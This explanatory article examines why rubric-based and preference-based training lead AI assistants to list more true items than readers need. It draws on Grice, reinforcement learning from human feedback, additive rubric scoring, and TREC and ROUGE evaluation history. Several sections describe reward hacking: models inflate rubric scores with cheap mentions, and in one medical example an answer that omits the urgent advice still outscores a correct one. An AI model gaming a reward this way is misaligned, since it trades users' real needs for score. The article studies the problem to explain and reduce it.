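# Over-enumeration in AI assistants: why training for coverage produces answers that list everything

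## What over-enumeration is and how it differs from length

Over-enumeration is the fault of including items in an answer that are accurate and on topic but that the reader does not need for the question they asked. AI assistants often respond to a narrow question with every fact, caveat and option they can supply. One explanation is their training. If developers reward a model for each expected item in its answers, and penalise unneeded items little or not at all, training will favour answers that list everything.

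Suppose a cook asks an assistant how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. A good answer is one sentence:

> About eleven minutes in boiling water, for a large egg straight from the refrigerator.

A longer answer begins with the same sentence and carries on:

> Eggs take longer to boil at high altitude because water boils at a lower temperature there. Six minutes is enough for a soft yolk. You can also steam eggs or use a pressure cooker. Older eggs peel more easily than fresh ones. A green ring around the yolk is harmless. Boiled eggs keep for about a week in the refrigerator. Eggs are a common allergen.

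All seven added sentences are true, but a cook at sea level needs none of them. The soft-yolk time answers a different question. Steaming and pressure cooking are options for someone still choosing a method, and this cook has already chosen one. The cook can ask about peeling, green rings and storage later if they come up. Someone about to eat an egg almost certainly knows the allergen warning already.

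The altitude sentence is harder to judge. A cook in La Paz needs it, because eleven minutes there may leave the yolk soft. So whether a sentence is surplus depends on who is asking and what they want to do.

### Padding, repetition, hedging and error

Studies often group over-enumeration with other faults. Padding adds words without adding an item, as when an answer opens by praising the question. Repetition gives the same item twice. Over-enumeration also differs from factual error because all the items it involves are true.

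*OPENLGAUGE* (2025), by Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, describes an automatic method for marking faults in text. One of its worked examples is a short answer that has both padding and surplus. The question asks for Dr. Heywood Floyd's mission in a summary of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The answer opens with "According to the summary provided", which the method flags as unnecessary words. It then states the mission, to investigate a buried artifact, and goes on to describe the Moonbus ride and the monolith, which the method flags as unnecessary detail. Both flags count against a single quality, conciseness, so readers can't tell from the overall score of 3 out of 5 which fault lowered it.

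Hedging is harder to separate from over-enumeration, because a caveat can be a hedge or an extra item. "I think it's about eleven minutes" is a hedge because it lowers the stated confidence in an item the cook needs. "Eggs are a common allergen" adds a new item without changing that confidence. OpenAI (2025) gave a rule of thumb for hedges in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Models should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour, and a confident right answer ranks above a hedged right one. (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) has since reorganized the document around five values.) The rule was written for uncertainty, but it also works fairly well for caveats that add items. It favours the altitude warning, which changes what a cook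 in La Paz does, over the allergen warning, which changes almost nobody's behaviour.

### Length and relevance vary independently

Relevance is how well the content of an answer serves the question. Short and long answers can each be relevant or irrelevant, but length is easy to confuse with irrelevance because long answers have more room for irrelevant material. The four answers below, to a visitor who asks how to get from the station to the museum, show each combination.

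| Answer | Length | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| "Take tram 4 to the last stop." | Short | High |
| "The museum has a good café." | Short | Low |
| Twelve walking directions, in a town without trams, where the visitor needs every turn | Long | High |
| The right tram, then the other lines from the station, the ticket classes, the museum's history and its rules on bags | Long | Low |

Two measures from search engine research can quantify the difference. Recall is the share of the needed items that an answer contains, and precision is the share of the answer's items that the reader needs. The twelve walking directions score 100% on both. If the last answer in the table has ten items and the visitor needs only the tram, its recall is 100% and its precision is 10%. Adding another true item never lowers recall but can easily lower precision, so researchers often combine the two in a single number,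 the F-measure.

Coverage, the share of a list of expected items that an answer contains, is a form of recall, and relevance is a form of precision. If whoever writes the list includes items the reader does not need, an answer can get full marks for coverage by over-enumerating.

Shortening an answer does not by itself raise its precision. Cutting every second item from the long museum answer may well remove the tram. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), making a trained model's answers 42% shorter did not restore their quality.

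### Grice's standard

People routinely make this choice without a scoring formula. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) sets out rules that they seem to follow. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which each remark should suit the purpose of the exchange. His two maxims of quantity are "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". His maxim of relation is "Be relevant". He wrote that a person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A person mixing a cake does not want to be handed an oven cloth, though it may be welcome later.

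Grice put his maxim of brevity under manner, which covers how a speaker says something, and kept it separate from his maxims about how much information to give. The same distinction separates length from over-enumeration. A briefly worded answer can still list more items than the reader needs, just as a helper can quickly hand over six screws when the job needs four.

Grice was less sure of his rule against giving too much information than of his other rules. He allowed that the excess might only waste time, but noted that it can also raise side issues and confuse people, and that listeners may assume it has a point and look for one. An earlier example in "Logic and Conversation" shows how this happens. Someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The remark is true and is about the friend and his job,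 but it makes the listener wonder what the friend has been up to.

Grice also suspected that the maxim of relevance made a separate rule against excess unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Wilson and Sperber later went further and argued for deriving his principles from more general ones, within a theory of relevance.

An item can be accurate and on topic and still not belong in an answer. Thousands of true sentences about eggs meet both conditions, so the limit on how many to include has to come from the purpose of the question. Grice admitted that he found questions about relevance, such as how it shifts during a conversation, "exceedingly difficult".

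### When the full list is the answer

Sometimes the reader wants everything. A researcher who asks for a survey of the literature on a drug wants the obscure trials too. A traveller who asks for a packing checklist would rather skip ten unneeded lines than leave the passport at home. These readers need a full list, so giving them one is not over-enumeration. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats ResearchQA, a test built from research questions, as a case where breadth is the goal.

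There is also a decent argument for some listing when the reader has asked a narrow question, because an assistant usually knows little about the person typing. It cannot tell whether the cook lives in La Paz, and a sentence about altitude takes little time to read and helps if the cook does. The strength of the argument depends on how likely the reader is to need the item and how much trouble leaving it out would cause. It may well justify the sentence about altitude, but it does not justify mentioning the green ring.

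### How developers train assistants

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to requests instead of continuing the text. The training stages after these matter most for over-enumeration.

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The usual formula links the numbers to the choices. If *R(A)* and *R(B)* are the rewards for two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

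$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Next, in reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score if the assistant drifts too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

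Records of which answers people preferred do not include their reasons. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tried to supply reasons by building pairs of answers that differed in a known way. To teach relevance, they paired an answer to the question with an answer to a related but different question. To teach thoroughness, they had a language model merge the two most upvoted answers and ranked the result above answers with fewer votes. Both choices are sensible, but no pair compares a sufficient answer with the same answer plus seven true but unnecessary points. The relevance pairs penalize only answers to the wrong question, and the thoroughness pairs favour combining answers.

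Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model as the grader. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result without a grader, but it can't check medical advice this way. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues addressed this gap in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) by giving the grader a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. Their best version improved scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, by up to 31% relative to a common method in which a language model rates the whole answer on a scale.

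The most common way to turn a rubric into a reward is additive scoring. The grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight. Suppose a rubric for the egg question gives five points for a correct time, two for mentioning altitude, two for mentioning storage and one for containing no false statement. The one-sentence answer earns 0.6, and the eight-sentence answer earns 1.0. The first three criteria are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by including something, while the last is absence-based, meaning that an answer meets it by avoiding a fault. The only fault this rubric covers is a false statement, so an answer loses no points for including unnecessary material.

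### Two explanations for the long answers

Optimizing any score that stands in for quality encourages reward hacking, which means raising the score while moving away from what it was meant to measure. In language models, reward hacking often shows up as longer answers. Length bias is a grader's preference for longer answers regardless of content, and the best-known early evidence for it predates rubric rewards.

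Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained small language models with the preference method on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of general questions with human ratings, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, and 27% on a dialogue dataset. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53% remained, perhaps because answers there were already close to the length limit.

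Next they dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On dialogue the figures were 64% and 63%. Human raters favored longer answers only slightly, choosing the longer WebGPT answer in 55.7% of comparisons. The reward model trained on their ratings amplified this preference, giving scores that had a 0.72 correlation with length.

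That is good evidence that preference training favoured long answers. It is weaker evidence that raters valued length itself, because a longer answer usually contains more, and Singhal and colleagues allowed that length may reflect informativeness. In one of their controls, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of WebGPT comparisons, although those answers were longer on average than the ones from length-only training. Length-only training had therefore changed something besides the word count.

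There are two rival explanations for why assistants list everything. Graders may favour long answers, which extra items help to produce, or they may award points for each item, which makes answers longer as a by-product. Padding the one-sentence egg answer with empty phrases should raise its score only if graders favour length. If they reward each item, an answer that fits all eight into thirty words should still score highly. A length limit should stop over-enumeration if graders favour length, but if they reward each item, a model under the same limit will write terser lists.

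Both could be true of the same grader, and they are hard to tell apart in a reward model trained on bare preferences, because nobody wrote down what earns the reward. In a rubric, the criteria are written down. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. The absence-based category also includes criteria against errors, so criteria against unneeded material carried less than 8.6%. The imbalance fits the view that graders reward each added item, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and the imbalance does not prove that the weighting caused the behaviour.

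## Theory: why adding up points rewards listing

The arithmetic of an additive reward shows which answers it favours before anyone trains a model on it. For a rubric with *m* criteria, let *wᵢ* be the weight of criterion *i*, and let *sᵢ* be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_m s_m}{W}$$

where *W* is the sum of the positive weights. Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults. In the version that *RAR^2* (2026) sets out, negative weights count in the numerator but not in *W*, so an answer with every wanted item and no faults scores exactly 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the same formula and cuts off totals below 0 or above 1.

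### Each criterion pays a fixed rate

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion *i*. If all the weights are positive, the average reward is

$$E[R] = \frac{w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_m p_m}{W}$$

Raising *pᵢ* by one percentage point raises the average reward by *wᵢ*/*W* of a percentage point. That rate does not depend on how hard the criterion is or on what else the answer gets right. This holds even when criteria tend to be met together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

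One training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient already knows, earns 8.

Because the criteria carry equal weight but differ in difficulty, an optimizer gains most from the easy ones. A correct decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while a reminder to drink water takes almost nothing beyond pretraining. Suppose each is worth 1/20 of the reward. If the same amount of training could raise either the chance of a correct decision from 10% to 12% or the chance of the reminder from 40% to 70%, the decision would add 0.001 to the average reward and the reminder 0.015.

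In a larger example, someone writes that they hit their head last night and have vomited twice this morning. They should go to an emergency department now. The rubric has twenty equally weighted criteria, and one of them is telling the person to go. Three more cover useful points, such as not driving there and telling the staff about blood thinners. Another twelve cover things that are easy to mention, including rest, fluids, cold packs, screen time and bicycle helmets.

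| Answer | Criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and three useful points | 4 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Twelve easy mentions without the decision | 12 of 20 | 0.60 |
| The decision, three useful points and twelve easy mentions | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |

The answer without advice to go to hospital scores three times as much as the short answer that includes it. The sixteen-item answer over-enumerates and scores highest.

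Giving the decision more weight only partly helps. If the decision has weight *w* and the other criteria have weight 1, the short answer earns (*w* + 3)/(*w* + 19) and the twelve mentions earn 12/(*w* + 19). The short answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 9. But no weight puts it ahead of the sixteen-item answer, which also contains the decision and earns twelve more points.

A penalty for unneeded material has to be large to make a difference. Suppose the rubric gains a criterion of weight −5 against such material. The sixteen-item answer falls to 11/20, still well above 4/20. Because the grader's verdict is yes or no, surplus items after the first add nothing to the penalty.

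A topic also counts for more when the rubric has more criteria on it. If the rubric's writer splits home care into six criteria instead of one, it can be worth six times as many points. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, avoids this by fixing the total weight of each category, so adding checks to a category only splits the same weight among more of them.

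Imperfect grading changes the rates. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between a grader's average score for answers that meet a criterion and its average score for answers that do not. A criterion's real rate is its weight multiplied by this gap. With yes-or-no verdicts from a small model, Mistral-7B, the gap averaged 0.71 instead of the ideal 1, and it varied widely between criteria. Graders may recognise a plain mention more reliably than a sound decision, which would reward mentions even more, relative to decisions, than their weights suggest. This is a guess, because the average combines all kinds of criteria. Whatever the gap, a criterion's rate still does not depend on the rest of the answer.

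The points for each criterion are independent of the other criteria because the score is a sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes flat sums because they treat the rubric as an unordered checklist and leave out how criteria depend on one another. If a group of criteria all had to be met before any of them counted, the points for each would depend on the others.

### The model does not see the rubric

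In ordinary rubric training, the model answers the prompt without seeing the criteria, so it has to cover whatever the rubric might contain. If an item has probability *h* of being on the rubric and would earn *w*/*W* if it were, including it adds *h* × *w*/*W* on average. When surplus items aren't penalized, including it raises the average score whenever *h* is above zero.

If one in ten rubrics for cooking questions gives points for mentioning allergens, a warning that eggs are a common allergen earns, on average, a tenth of the points it would earn if every rubric rewarded it. A model that always adds the warning therefore scores higher than one that never does. This helps explain why an answer can contain items that its own rubric does not mention, since those items would have earned points on the rubrics for similar questions.

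### Listing as a hedge against an unclear question

The user's meaning can be uncertain too. Suppose someone asks, "How do I reset my watch?" They may want to set the time, restart a frozen smartwatch or erase one before selling it. Assume that the three readings are equally likely and that answering the right one is worth 1. Each item the user reads after the first subtracts *c*, and a clarifying question subtracts *q*.

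| Strategy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Answer one reading | 1/3 |
| Answer all three | 1 − 2*c* |
| Ask which one, then answer | 1 − *q* |

Listing beats guessing when *c* is below 1/3, and asking beats listing when *q* is below 2*c*. With *n* equally likely readings, these limits become 1/*n* and (*n* − 1)*c*, so a long list is harder to justify than a short one.

Readings are rarely equally likely. If an extra item has probability *p* of being needed and is worth *v* if needed, adding it helps the user when *pv* > *c*.

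Grading a single answer for coverage sets *c* to zero. A clarifying question also earns nothing, because it covers no readings and the exchange ends before the user can reply. Listing every reading then earns the full 1, so it scores higher than guessing however many readings there are.

Human preference labels have a similar limitation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out that annotators usually rank candidates for the assistant's next turn without seeing what would follow. They suspect that this favours complete but presumptuous answers over clarifying questions. Their example doesn't fit the hedge model well, though, because GPT-4 and Gemini each answered an ambiguous question about football for one sense of the word when they could have covered both. A model can hedge only if it detects the ambiguity,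 and human annotators may mark down a list that a coverage grader would reward.

Some newer tests do penalize interaction. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RegretBench, in which a program draws the user's intent at random from a list of equally likely readings. The assistant earns 1 point for settling on the right reading and loses points for every token it writes and for unhelpful questions. Because it must settle on one reading, it can't earn the point by listing them all. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) counts each answer in a message as a separate turn, so listing uses up turns just as asking does.

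Whether asking beats listing depends on how much effort each takes the user. For web search, *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (2021) put that effort at 8.3 for answering a clarifying question, 6.3 for reading a result's snippet and 17.0 for reading a document. If a query has three interpretations, listing them adds two surplus snippets, or 12.6, so asking takes less effort. If it has two, listing adds one surplus snippet, or 6.3, and takes less effort than asking unless the user has to open a whole document. Sentences in a chat answer may well take less effort to read than search snippets, which would favour listing for slightly more interpretations.

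The watch example also assumes that one question always reveals the right reading. Suppose the reply does so only 70% of the time and the assistant otherwise guesses. Asking then earns 0.8 − *q*. If *c* is 0.05, listing earns 0.9, which is more than asking earns even if *q* is zero. Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model of search. In their model, systems should ask more as results take more effort to assess, but questions that barely improve the search are not worth the user's time. They had no data to estimate the model's parameters.

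*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) asked three annotators whether, for each of 100 ambiguous questions, they would rather answer a clarifying question or get answers to every reading. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full set of answers in 33, with no majority in the other 8. All three wanted the full set in only five cases, none with more than three readings. Five cases are few, but they fit a model in which lists burden the reader more as the number of readings grows.

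### Why faults are harder to list than contents

A rubric could in principle penalize unnecessary content. But its writer can find what an answer needs by looking at one good answer, while the true sentences that an answer should leave out are practically endless. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) argues that modelling the true reward as well as possible means eliciting all the criteria behind it. Nobody can do that for unnecessary content by listing each sentence to leave out. Rubrics do contain some penalties. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) used a set in which 415 of 3,934 criteria have negative weights.

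A writer can instead set a general limit, such as "gives only the boiling time". *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which proposes a precision objective for rubric training, classes such limits as absence-based criteria. But a broader limit, such as "includes only what the user needs", requires the grader to decide what the user needs, which is harder than finding a phrase. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a general criterion requiring answers to stay in scope and suit the asker. A second model reviewed a sample of the grader's "not met" verdicts on the starting model's answers and judged 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

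Economists have studied the same problem in pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer (the principal) who hires a worker (the agent) for several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of this expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

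In the model's simplest form, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour on either is equally tiring. If the employer pays anything for measured output, only the measured task earns money, so the worker puts all their effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus, and prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage.

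Their more general formula covers tasks that compete less completely. For a worker who does not mind risk, and who should put some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ measures how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of the measured one, and *C*₂₂ measures how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the best rate is below *B*₁. The best rate can be negative, which means the employer charges the worker for measured output. When the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the best rate is above *B*₁.

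In a rubric, the measured task is including the expected items, and the largely unmeasured task is leaving out what the reader does not need. The comparison with a worker is loose, because a language model has no working hours and draws no wage. The two tasks compete for the reader's attention, and the closest thing to a fixed wage is the starting model, which gives tolerable answers before any rubric reward. Rewarding coverage could improve both tasks if they help each other, for example if learning more medicine also taught a model which points matter to a patient.

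*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied this kind of economics to AI by comparing reward functions to contracts that cannot cover every contingency. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) then modeled a reward that counts only some of the things people value, where all of those things draw on shared, limited resources. It proved that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could trade a little of it for more of a rewarded one and score better.

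The theorem predicts that a reward that counts coverage and omits focus will produce answers with as little focus as possible. This prediction is too strong for a rubric, because the theorem assumes that the reward keeps rising as the rewarded attributes increase, and a rubric reward stops at 1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender, optimizing two of four valued attributes raised total value at first and lowered it only later. A little training for coverage may therefore improve answers that leave out too much.

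### How far the argument goes

Part of the argument holds for any optimizer, because the fixed rates and the ranking in the head-injury table are properties of the reward. They would be the same if a developer only sampled many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, and a developer could check them before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, compared with 1.1 for a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points. Naming an item did not raise the reward on science questions, where the criteria ask for steps such as a derivation and do not accept a mention.

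As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges, whether training moves a model towards those points is a separate question. Its experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers earn the same reward. The model therefore has to produce a low-effort item occasionally before training can make it common.

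*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that a yes-or-no reward gives the strongest signal when half the sampled answers succeed. If the model mentions an item half the time, a group of eight answers will almost certainly include some with it and some without it. If the model reaches the correct decision 1% of the time, only about 8% of such groups will contain it. An item that the model always mentions gives no signal, because the answers don't differ on it. Training should therefore act fastest on items that the model already includes fairly often but not always, such as many caveats and side remarks.

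The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model changes what training aims for. If *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model writes answer *y*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the head-injury example, the sixteen-item answer scores 0.6 more than the short one. If the starting model writes the short answer 100 times as often as the long one, the ideal trained model with *β* at 0.2 still writes the short answer about 5 times as often. With *β* at 0.1, it writes the long answer about 4 times as often. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but the reward makes the long answer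 more likely at either setting.

Practical algorithms only approximate this formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, so these values of *β* do not carry over to real training runs. The trade-off still appears in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which also measured appropriateness, a score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Training without a penalty raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the strongest penalty, appropriateness fell only to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. A penalty a quarter as strong also eliminated most of the coverage gain, yet appropriateness still fell to 27.9.

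Theory therefore shows that adding up points creates an incentive to list, but not how large that incentive is. How much a model over-enumerates depends on what it wrote before training, how long training lasts, how strong the penalty is and which mentions the grader accepts. Only experiments can measure the combined effect.

The incentive is also harmless where listing serves the user, which under the earlier rule means that *pv* exceeds *c* for most of the items. A warning that applies to one patient in a thousand can meet that condition if missing it could be fatal. Nearly every item in a literature review has a high *p*, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the additive reward did slightly better there than the grouped alternative. On ResearchQA, the smaller model scored 62.9 after additive training and 61.1 after grouped training. The grouped version sometimes left out niche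 cases that the additive version listed.

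## Studies of scoring methods for summaries and answers

Scoring methods that favour listing are much older than rubric rewards. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a contest for question-answering programs as part of its yearly Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). According to NIST's *Proceedings*, this was the first TREC with significant participation in definition questions, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" The programs searched news articles and returned excerpts. People graded these excerpts, so the length bias of a language model grader can't explain why the scores favoured listing.

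### How TREC scored definitions

In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees tested the scoring method before the contest on 25 questions and eight sets of answers. A human assessor listed facts about the subject, called nuggets, and marked as vital those that a good definition must contain. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" the vital nuggets covered his acting, his accident and his treatment, while his autobiography and activism were optional. The assessor then checked which nuggets each answer contained. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) report that in the contest itself, assessors drew up the list from all the programs' pooled answers, without knowing which program had produced each one.

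Recall was the share of vital nuggets that an answer contained, and optional nuggets did not affect it. Voorhees ruled out using recall alone, because a program could then get full marks by returning every article in the collection. Precision was harder to measure because it requires counting all the facts in an answer, which assessors in an earlier trial had found unworkable. For example, one answer about Reeve contained the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could be one fact or several.

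Voorhees instead based precision on an answer's length. Each nugget in an answer, vital or optional, added 100 characters to its allowance, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer answer, precision was the allowance divided by the length.

The method penalized only length beyond an allowance, so a short answer could include a good deal of surplus without penalty. The Reeve answer contained two vital nuggets and one optional nugget, which gave it an allowance of 300 characters. It used only about 170, even with the *Rear Window* fragment and the words "the name attraction", neither of which added a nugget, so its precision was 1.

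### Weighting recall against precision

With precision *P* and recall *R*, the formula for the F-measure is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The parameter *β* sets how heavily recall counts relative to precision. At *β* = 1 the two have equal weight. Voorhees used 5, which treats recall as five times as important as precision, and called the value arbitrary.

Suppose a reader needs eight facts. Answer A gives six of them and nothing else, so its precision (counted in facts instead of characters) is 1 and its recall is 0.75. Answer B gives all eight plus 24 others, so its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1. At *β* = 5, A scores 26 × 0.75 / 25.75, or 0.76, and B scores 26 × 0.25 / 7.25, or 0.90.

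| *β* | Answer A | Answer B | Most unneeded facts B could contain without falling behind A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 66 |

The same two answers can therefore finish in either order, depending on a number that someone has to choose.

Voorhees's trial gave some support for choosing a high *β*. Assessors also gave each set of answers an overall grade, and the two sets with the highest grades were fairly long, averaging 936 and 1,121 characters. A much shorter set, averaging 165 characters, scored highest only when Voorhees lowered *β*. Length alone was not enough, since the longest set came sixth at *β* = 5. But the preference for fuller answers was partly built into the overall grade, because its formula gave content much more weight than organization, the part where assessors marked answers down for irrelevant material.

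### A baseline that returned almost everything

The contest produced a clear example of a score that favoured extra material. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a simple program they built after submitting their official entries, to give every group a baseline. The program went through the 1,000 top-ranked documents and copied each sentence that mentioned the subject. It skipped a sentence if more than 70% of its words had already appeared, and stopped once the answer passed 4,000 characters, or roughly 800 words.

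This baseline scored 0.49 and beat all entries from other groups. Xu and colleagues' three entries, which used far more elaborate language processing, scored between 0.52 and 0.555. The median entry scored 0.192.

For example, a 4,000-character answer that contains ten nuggets, including every vital one, has an allowance of 1,000 characters and a precision of 0.25. It scores 0.90, the same as answer B.

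Xu and colleagues suggested that the baseline ranked high either because the technology was immature or because long answers had "fooled" the score, which weighted recall heavily. Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, tested the second explanation by recalculating the scores at different values of *β*. Their own program, from MIT, had scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620 characters, while the winning entry's answers averaged 2,059. At *β* = 1, the MIT program scored almost the same as the winning entry and significantly better than the baseline. The baseline's high rank therefore depended on the weight given to recall, though the technology may well have been immature too.

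The scores were also noisy. The MIT group submitted the same answers three times and received 0.309 once and 0.282 twice, because assessors missed different nuggets each time. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that, with 50 questions, two scores had to differ by at least 0.1 to show a real difference with 95% confidence. The baseline's lead over the MIT program meets that threshold, but the best entry's lead over the baseline does not.

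Developers could adjust these programs by hand to raise their scores, though no algorithm trained the programs to do so. Xu and colleagues write that they gave the baseline a high length limit because the score favoured recall. They also calculated that perfect precision would have raised their best entry's score from 0.555 to 0.614, and perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797. A team reading those figures would try to find more facts before trying to cut surplus ones.

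The contest is less informative about narrow questions. It assumed that the user was an average newspaper reader who wanted to know more about a name or term, and such a reader would welcome some breadth. Hildebrandt and colleagues argued that no single *β* is correct, since a student writing a term paper wants high recall and someone asking a question on a handheld device wants the opposite. They also doubted the lists of vital nuggets, which for the eye care company Bausch & Lomb included the number of employees but not the location of its headquarters. If the choices were that arbitrary, program developers could hardly learn from them which facts to leave out.

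NIST lowered *β* to 3 the next year, the value at which answers A and B tie. It kept the length allowance.

### Summaries and length limits

ROUGE, a standard score for summaries since 2004, compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. Its recall form is the share of the reference's words, or short runs of words, that also appear in the summary. If the reference is "The bridge will close on Monday for repairs", the summary "The bridge will close on Monday" matches six of the eight words and scores 0.75. A copy of the whole news article would probably match all eight and score 1.

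Contest organizers dealt with this by limiting the length of summaries, so that unneeded material took up room that a needed fact could have used. But a recall score never falls when a summary gets longer, so a program that has already included everything important can fill the remaining space without lowering its score. Versions of ROUGE that include precision partly avoid this problem, but they still compare words and don't measure whether a reader needs a fact. Kartáč and colleagues note that ROUGE is still widely used despite its limited agreement with human judgments.

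Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human preferences in place of ROUGE in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to short summaries of Reddit posts. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the influence of length.

Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coverage measured how much of the post's important information a summary contained. Models trained on human feedback did better on all four ratings than models trained only on example summaries, especially on coverage. None of the four ratings specifically measured unneeded material.

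One post came from a man about to go on a first date at the beach. The model trained on examples summarized it as a date with a girl he had met a few days ago, and included his question about what to bring and do. The model trained on feedback left out how recently they had met, but added that the date was tomorrow, that he was cycling there and that he was a bit nervous. Its closing "Thanks!" is padding, but the cycling is relevant because he wants to know what to bring.

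Length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training in the larger 6.7-billion-parameter models. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. So preference training produced fuller summaries even under a tight limit, and people liked them for more than their length.

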